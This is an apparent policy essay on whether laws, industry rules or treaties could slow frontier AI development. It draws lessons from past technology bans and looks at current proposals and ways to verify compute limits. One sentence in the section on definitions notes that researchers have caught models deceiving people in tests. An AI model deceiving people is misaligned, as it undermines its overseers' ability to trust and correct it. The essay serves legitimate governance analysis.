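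Patent filings provide similar but less clear evidence. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, writes that the moratorium appears to have slowed European patent filings ever since. But WIPO dates the moratorium to the mid-1990s, several years before approvals stopped, so some of the slowdown may have had another cause.

The block probably did little to delay the leading GM crops. Farmers worldwide already grew them on 58.7 million hectares in 2002, and American companies kept testing new ones. Crops that mattered more to European farmers fared worse. Sugar beet fell from about 16 percent of European trial notifications in the 1990s to about 1 percent after 2001, and oilseed rape fell from 21 to 3 percent. BASF also cancelled its projects aimed only at Europe.

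AI developers have no separate European product to cancel, so the GM case is better evidence about a US release ban than a European one. A US ban would close most of the market for any American model. The GM case contradicts the assumption that development continues as long as the law permits it.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. Several signatories were doing such work themselves. Smyth describes the result as an international moratorium that scientists imposed on themselves.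 They are generally thought to have obeyed it.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could go ahead under precautions that matched the risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines for scientists with NIH grants. They required sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria for riskier work and still forbade a few experiments. Regulators relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

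Any delay to recombinant DNA technology was short. Genentech, one of the first companies to use it, was founded in 1976 and produced human insulin in bacteria with its partners two years later. The rules did affect which team succeeded first. A rival team from Harvard wanted to use the natural human gene, which required the strictest containment, so it took its experiment to a military research site in England and failed there. Genentech's team built the gene from chemicals, and the strictest rules did not apply to synthetic genes.

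Few laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and most of their leaders knew one another. They expected to publish anything they achieved, so a violator would have had to hide the result or admit the violation. There was also hardly any industry yet. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts this with AI, arguing that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may manage to. The moratorium might have been much harder to agree on in 1978, when Genentech and Harvard were racing to make insulin.

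### Supersonic flight over land

A US ban appears to have stopped supersonic civil flight. Since 1973, the United States has forbidden civil aircraft to fly faster than sound over land without special permission, because of the noise. Few people have flown supersonically since, and no scheduled flights are supersonic today.

Supersonic airliners seem to have been failing before the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, when the government was paying most of its cost. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, the British-French airliner, in January 1973, about two months before the government issued the ban. Officials had proposed the ban in 1970, so airlines and politicians may have been reacting to the prospect of it. But Concorde could still cross the Atlantic, its best route, at full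 speed, and only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, ever bought it. It carried about 100 passengers and burned far more fuel per passenger than a Boeing 747.

NASA and American aircraft makers studied a successor to Concorde in the 1990s, largely for ocean routes that the ban on supersonic flight over land did not affect, and abandoned it in 1999. The ban did remove routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which might have supported a better aircraft than Concorde. Test flights were still possible, and the American start-up Boom broke the sound barrier with a small test aircraft in January 2025, five months before President Trump ordered the government to repeal the ban. Weak demand probably explains most of the long gap, though the ban made a poor market smaller.

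Frontier AI developers don't have the demand problem that supersonic flight had, so the supersonic ban is weak evidence that a modest legal restriction would end frontier AI development.

### Europe's data-protection law

The GDPR, the privacy law that Italy used against ChatGPT, took effect across the EU in May 2018. It made digital products costlier to develop and limited how companies could profit from personal data, but it did not ban any technology. It is the closest case to AI, and economists have studied its effects on new companies and new products.

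Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture investment in young technology companies in the EU with investment in the United States and the rest of the world. After May 2018, when enforcement began, the number of EU deals and the amounts raised fell relative to those elsewhere. The effects were largest for newer companies and those that worked with data or sold to consumers. The law's adoption in 2016 had a much smaller effect. INFORMS reported in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* that the drop in deals appeared within a year of enforcement.

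Estimates of the fall in investment vary. A DCI press release on an early version of the research reports 26.1 percent fewer deals a month and 33.8 percent less money per deal. If both applied to the same companies, total investment would have fallen by about half. According to AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*, the estimate in the published version is 36 percent.

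These figures also exaggerate the worldwide loss if investors moved money from Europe to the United States. Suppose an investor moves $1 million from a company in Berlin to one in Boston. European investment falls by $1 million and the gap between Europe and the United States grows by $2 million, but worldwide investment does not change. There is some evidence that American investors reduced their role in European companies. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that these investors became less likely to lead a group of investors in a European company or to fund one alone.

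The effect on apps is more disputed. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They report that about a third of the apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and that the rate at which new apps entered the store then fell by 47.2 percent. Using a model of how people choose apps, they estimate that the GDPR would eventually reduce the benefit to users by 32 percent.

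Because the GDPR covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, Janßen and colleagues had no obvious group of unaffected apps to compare against. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue that the paper mostly measured Google's removal of outdated apps. In December 2017 Google announced minimum technical standards for apps, and it later removed those that had not been updated. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no sudden break, losing about 8 percent of its apps in the period before the law and about 10 percent after it.

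This objection is strong against the claim that the GDPR removed a third of apps, but weaker against the fall in new apps. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total, which a purge of old apps would not explain. But Google also tightened its reviews and changed its search results around that time, and either change could have held new apps back. Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers is more direct evidence. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers who had gone out of business could not answer, so the survey may understate the effect.

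Most of the projects the GDPR discouraged were small. Hiring a lawyer can cost an app developer more than the app earns, but it makes no difference to a company that spends billions on computing. A similar law could leave frontier developers with fewer new competitors without delaying their next model.

### Where frontier AI stands

The table compares the cases on five points that affect how easily developers can get around a restriction and how much they would gain by doing so.

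| | Capable actors | Cost of entry | Expected profit | Rivals outside the restriction | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells, 2001 | A few laboratories, then many | Moderate | Distant and uncertain | Israel, Britain, Singapore and others | Easy where scientists need federal grants |
| GM crops in the EU, 1998–2004 | Several large companies, many institutes | High, over 8 to 12 years | High in the Americas, low in Europe | The United States, China and others | Easy in fields, hard in laboratories |
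| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Few laboratories | Low | Little yet | Almost none | Hard, but scientists wanted to publish |
| Supersonic flight over US land, since 1973 | A few aircraft makers | Billions of dollars | Low | Britain, France, the Soviet Union | Very easy, because of the noise |
| GDPR, since 2018 | Vast numbers of developers | Very low | Small for most | Few, if they want European users | Easy for apps, hard for their use of data |
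| Frontier AI, 2026 | A handful of companies | Billions of dollars | Very high | Chinese developers, 6 to 9 months behind | Easy for data centres, hard for what runs on them |

Frontier AI has few developers for inspectors to watch, and competing with them is so expensive that nobody could quickly replace one that stopped. Both facts make a ban more likely to work. In stem-cell research, by contrast, a university with a rich donor could set up a new laboratory within a few years.

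The profits expected from AI would make a ban much less effective. None of the other technologies attracted nearly as much investment. High profits give companies more reason to lobby against a ban, look for exceptions or move abroad, and give rival governments more reason to welcome them. Foreign competition is harder to compare. Stem-cell researchers in Israel and Britain were already near the frontier in 2001, while Chinese AI developers are still some way behind it, so an American ban could initially have a larger effect on the frontier in AI than in stem-cell research.

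AI training is also harder to detect than a sonic boom or a field of maize. The recombinant DNA moratorium worked partly because scientists wanted credit for their results and had to publish to get it. Companies can profit from an AI model without publishing how they made it, or use it privately to build the next one.

All these comparisons are weakest when it comes to companies using their newest models in their own research, since a GM potato doesn't help its breeder design the next one. A ban that also stopped this use would slow research in a way that the GM moratorium could not.

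AI also moves much faster. American stem-cell scientists took about three years to begin recovering, while a three-year halt in frontier AI development would last longer than the time between the first ChatGPT and GPT-5. A restriction that fails after a few years might therefore have mattered little in crop breeding but a great deal in AI. But a year spent writing rules also mattered little for crops that needed ten years to develop, whereas the AI models a government meant to restrict could be obsolete by the time its rules were ready.

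### Which bans people remember

The lesson from other technologies depends largely on the choice of cases. Even American nuclear power, a favourite example, does not isolate the effect of regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules raised costs, but electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Astral Codex Ten uses the case to show how far regulators can hold back a technology, writing that the commission prevented any plant from being built between 1975 and 2023. But dozens of reactors started up in those years, though companies had ordered them earlier.

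Failed bans are easy to miss because those who break them have reason to hide it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Russia admitted this only in 1992. Someone comparing past bans in 1985 might have counted the treaty as a success.

Some successful bans are hard to identify because nobody knows which technologies people would have developed without them. Researchers also prefer cases that leave good records. Stem-cell scientists publish papers and European seed companies must register their trials, so economists can count both, but the same openness makes restrictions easier to enforce. The studied cases may therefore make bans look more effective than they would be against developers who work in secret. A fairer test would follow every restriction that governments adopted in a given decade, including the forgotten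 ones.

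## Could one rule bind every frontier developer?

A law that bound every American frontier developer would make the third premise false inside the United States, because no domestic rival could carry on. A treaty that also bound Chinese developers would make the fourth premise false. In Gan's race model, a common rule lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 months. But Gan assumes the rule, and a real one needs a legislature to pass it, a definition that officials can apply and some way to catch violators.

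### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill, unveiled on 23 September 2026, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers systems that match people across a broad range of tasks or could disempower humanity. It also covers any system that someone could easily modify to match people across that range, so a developer couldn't escape the ban by switching off a few abilities.

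The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a model. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Under the bill, individuals could face prison terms and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

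The bill's pause would directly restrain development, and it could last a long time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much smaller agency, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. If the new department took as long and then needed another year to write its rules, the pause would last two years. Chinese developers are probably six to nine months behind US developers. The bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls, but the pause would not depend on any of these. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

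The November elections improved the bill's prospects but did not make it likely to pass. Casar was still promoting it on 30 November, according to Common Dreams. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. President Trump could veto it, and an override requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Some people who want strict rules also have reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

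### Amodei's five rules

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asks Congress for a law that would let officials stop individual training runs. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Three of his five rules concern information and inspection. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally, or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model for dangers such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, and could block its release or further training. Evaluators with an employee's access would work at each developer, much as bank supervisors do at large banks.

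The other two rules would limit speed directly, one of them by linking capability to safety. UA.News reports that Amodei considered either capping the computing capacity that companies devote to making models more capable or setting capability thresholds that a model may not cross without matching safety measures. He prefers the thresholds and would let a regulator set them. A developer that reached one would have to stop until it had the matching safety measures, however long that took.

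The remaining rule, the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, would apply only to significantly more capable models. An agency could extend it substantially, and safety work would have narrow exceptions. Anthropic's own 14-day wait could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A legal waiting period needs a starting date that a developer can't fake. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash of the model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. For the next 10 to 90 days, staff could use that version only for safety testing, though they could continue training it. The post rejects halting training as well, partly because developers would then submit fewer versions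 for testing.

### How much would a waiting period slow research?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic could no longer control. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under Amodei's proposed law.

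Häggström deliberately made a generous assumption, that all progress stops during each wait. In practice researchers would keep working with the previous model. A different calculation takes this into account. Suppose that AI does the research, and that research speed is proportional to the ability C of the best model that researchers may use. Without a wait, ability grows exponentially at some rate k. With a wait of W months, researchers use the model that was newest W months ago:

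dC/dt = k × C(t − W).

Ability still grows exponentially, but at a lower rate λ, which satisfies

λ × e^(λW) = k.

The table gives the resulting doubling times. Its last column applies an AI Futures Project proposal, cited by annawang, that would allow only models trained at least nine months ago to do AI research.

| Doubling time without a wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
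| 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.2 months | 7.8 months | 10.7 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.2 months | 4.7 months | 7.2 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2.0 months | 2.4 months | 4.3 months |

A fixed wait slows progress little when progress is already slow, and much more when it is fast. Amodei aptly compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, though rods can also shut a reactor down and a fixed wait never stops the growth. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, objects that nothing in the essay would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The table shows that he is right about the wait. If AI researchers cut the doubling time from six months to one, a 90-day wait would hold it at 2.4 months, and progress would still be far faster than before. The capability thresholds could stop the acceleration if a regulator set them low enough and enforced them.

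These figures exaggerate the effect as long as people do much of the research, because people can have ideas without the newest model. They also rest on the assumption that chips are never the bottleneck.

### OpenAI's ceiling and the White House accord

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would raise the limit in steps. Before each step, a company would have to show that it could handle the risks of the new level of capability, starting by showing that people can see and understand what the model is doing.

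A ceiling of this kind would restrain development, since a company could breach it without releasing anything. But UA.News points out that OpenAI does not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that ignored the ceiling. OpenAI wants the whole industry to agree on common standards because otherwise a careful company would lose to a careless one. This is the third premise, and OpenAI is one of the companies it describes.

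The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is weaker still. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast or how far a company may develop AI. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that one company backing out of such promises is enough to endanger the public.

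| | Force | Release | Training | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Law, if passed | Needs federal approval | Superintelligence banned, advanced AI paused | Monitored |
| Amodei's rules | Law, if passed | Testers can block it | Testers and thresholds can block it | Wait of 60 to 90 days before research on new models |
| OpenAI's ceiling | No enforcer named | Follows from the ceiling | Capability rises in approved steps | Not specified |
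| White House accord | Voluntary | No limit | No limit | Internal controls and audits |

### Would the rules protect the companies that proposed them?

Opponents accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that a leading company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this accusation in 2025. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, repeated it after Amodei's essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules aimed at developers with large legal teams let those developers shut out newcomers.

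The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against rules that apply only near the frontier. A start-up with a small model would have no obligations under Amodei's proposed law, and the companies that could afford the lawyers would also face the delays. According to UA.News's summary, the economist Alex Tabarrok also argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly out of public view, while the public is watching this debate and distrusts the industry.

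Who benefits could depend on how the rule defines a covered model. If the waiting period applied only to models that beat the best in the world, followers could deploy each new model immediately and the leader's advantage would shrink. If it applied to any model much better than the developer's own last one, as annawang suggests, followers would have to wait too and the leader would keep its advantage. Anthropic, as a leader, would presumably prefer the second version, which would also do more to slow the frontier.

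Critics of Anthropic have a stronger case against its lobbying than against its essays. In October, a draft bill that the company had promoted leaked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. He agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay but notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported included none of them. One of the company's leading lobbyists has since promised to revise the draft. Amodei now says that federal law should be a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. thezvi agrees with him on all of this but doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a company couldn't game.

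### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes a private agreement between developers risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and a promise by rival developers to postpone better products looks like such an agreement. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled by promising to stop. A safety motive may not protect developers. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, ruling that it was up to Congress to weigh competition against such concerns.

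This antitrust objection applies far more to OpenAI's common standards than to a statute. Companies may lobby for a law together, and obeying it is not a conspiracy. A single company can also delay its own model without asking anyone. Congress could exempt specific safety agreements from the Sherman Act, which would let developers coordinate even if legislators could not agree on how fast development should go. But an exemption would only permit these agreements, and any company could still refuse to join.

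### Officials with a kill switch

Le Pogam mainly objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. The US government's actions in 2026 partly support this objection. The government withdrew Fable 5 from sale without notice in June and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use. By October its restrictions on new models amounted to a "de facto" licensing system. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

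But officials already have this power without a law, and a statute could limit it by requiring published thresholds, setting deadlines for decisions and letting companies appeal in court. Under the annawang proposal, for example, an auditor could let a developer use a named model early in an emergency, but a public body would have to confirm or revoke the permission within days. Courts are slow, however, so a company might win its appeal against an unjustified block only after its rivals had overtaken it.

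### Definitions that officials could apply

The Sanders–Casar bill requires officials to decide whether a system matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Existing models beat most people at many tasks and fail at others that a child can do, so two officials could reasonably disagree. The precursor definition may also be too broad. Researchers have already caught models deceiving people in tests, so the definition, read literally, could ban products now on sale.

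A second difficulty is that a developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but discovers many of the model's abilities only afterwards. A rule based on compute can therefore stop a run in advance, though compute becomes a less accurate guide to ability as algorithms improve. A rule based on ability measures what people worry about, but testers may apply it only after a dangerous model exists.

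OpenAI hopes to solve both problems with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a common measure that developers could use to compare models and set shared safety standards. If a model gives the n tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers can usually forecast a model's perplexity from smaller training runs, so a limit on it could apply before training.

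Perplexity would have missed most of the recent progress, though. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's own chart showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Perplexity does not cover post-training, the stage after pretraining, which produced most of the company's improvement over that period. Scores also depend on how each developer splits text into tokens. Regulators could fix that by scoring models per character on the same secret text, but a model trained on similar text would still look better than it was. A limit based on perplexity would also leave developers free to do far more post-training.

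Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project draw a harsher conclusion from these problems. They argue that nobody can yet reliably judge how dangerous a model may become, so regulators who decide case by case will end up approving companies that continue dangerously. This is an argument for a general halt, which requires fewer judgments about individual models. A halt still requires a definition of the work that must stop, but the definition can be cruder, such as a limit on compute.

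### A government that does not want to slow down

All of these laws need a president who will sign and enforce them, or a Congress that can override his veto. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he argues that strict rules could let China catch up. Overriding a veto would require many Republican votes.

Congress can sometimes get around a reluctant president by adding a measure to a bill he needs. In early December, legislators were trying this with three export-control bills, which they hoped to add to the annual defence bill. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the measures would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment and forbid sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Anthropic and OpenAI support them. None of the three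 would slow development in the United States, and there is not yet a similar bill to which Congress could attach a limit on how fast American companies develop AI.

States could act on their own. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, the Los Angeles Times reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so a state rule on their research would cover most American frontier developers. But it would also give them a reason to move researchers to Texas, and much of their computing capacity is already in other states.

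### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. The agreement does not limit what developers may train. When Amodei reviewed progress on 30 November, he credited the White House with the reporting channel and with encouraging further cooperation, and mentioned no other result.

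Rivals can set up a hotline months or years before they agree on real limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which each side could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. They first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972.

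Congress is considering a ban on selling chips to China, even though it might also want China to accept inspections. Stricter chip controls could help negotiations if Washington offered to relax them in exchange for verified limits, but they could also convince Beijing that any limits are meant to keep China behind. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be more modest than a freeze and might come first.

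### Proposals for a negotiated freeze

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. According to Fortune (2026), it would support a pause only if several well-resourced developers near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions. The company pointed to agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model and said developers would need a credible way to show they had slowed down. It gave few specifics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

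Sanders also takes arms control as his model, noting that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles. Inspectors from each country lived beside a missile plant in the other and checked what came out of it. The treaty lasted three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of secretly developing a banned missile.

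The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a detailed draft treaty in 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4. The coalition would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and countries would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen such chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take five years to reach the limit. The treaty would cap training runs well below the present frontier. Its supporters admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

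### How inspectors could check training

The first step is to count the chips. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number and buyer when it leaves the factory. The owner would report where it was installed and whether anyone had moved, sold or destroyed it. Every chip produced should then be either at a declared site or otherwise accounted for. The proposed American law on tracking Nvidia's exports would create part of such a register, although the law's purpose is to stop smuggling.

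Inspectors would then look for undeclared sites. A large data centre shows up in satellite images and electricity records. A site with 100,000 chips would need 150 megawatts if it used as much power per chip as xAI's Colossus.

Inspectors would count the chips at a declared site and check how cables connect them, because a large training run needs very fast links between thousands of chips. They could seal the links between groups of chips that the owner uses only to serve customers, much as nuclear inspectors seal stored material.

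Developers would also report large runs before starting them, and inspectors could compare the reports with what the hardware can do:

possible operations = chips × useful operations per second × time.

Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The declared training runs and the work for customers should add up to nearly that total. If inspectors could not explain 5 percent of it, 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations would be unaccounted for, close to what GPT-4 is thought to have taken to train. Small errors in the accounts could therefore hide a training run that was at the frontier in 2023, but not one near the frontier in 2026.

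The last step is to check that a reported run is the one that took place. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the weights they are training. Inspectors would sample some chips, ask the developer for the data and code behind each snapshot, and repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether they got the same result. The hashes in annawang's scheme would help by preventing a developer from swapping in a different model later. Repeating the training would require computers that both countries trust, and would expose valuable secrets unless the inspectors' equipment revealed only whether the results matched.

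### What could stay hidden

Existing chips are the largest gap in the accounts. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power in China is alone several times the computing power of Colossus. China also makes some of its own chips, which a register at Nvidia's suppliers would miss. Both governments would probably refuse to let foreigners into military data centres.

Suppose a country hides 5,000 chips, which need only about 7.5 megawatts, and wants to train a model that would take 100,000 of the same chips three months. Training it on the hidden chips would take five years. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the country could finish in about two and a half years by waiting 19 months for them to improve and then training for 11. With 1,000 hidden chips it would need almost four years, and with 20,000 about 14 months. These times would be longer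 if the treaty also slowed research on algorithms.

Inspectors could therefore miss some chips, as long as they kept hidden sites small and found them before such a run ended. The permitted size of undeclared clusters would have to shrink as algorithms improved. Fudenberg and Koh's result that secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain also suggests that detection matters, if we read their two firms as countries. The governments must also respond in time, and a country that has stopped for two years may need months to restart.

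Some kinds of development leave much less physical evidence than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, which looks much like serving customers on a meter. Researchers can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. A waiting period on internal use may be the hardest rule to check across a border, because using a finished model for research requires no new buildings, new chips or large training runs. Evaluators inside an American company could see this use in its logs, but a Chinese developer would have to give the same access to people whom Beijing might regard as American spies.
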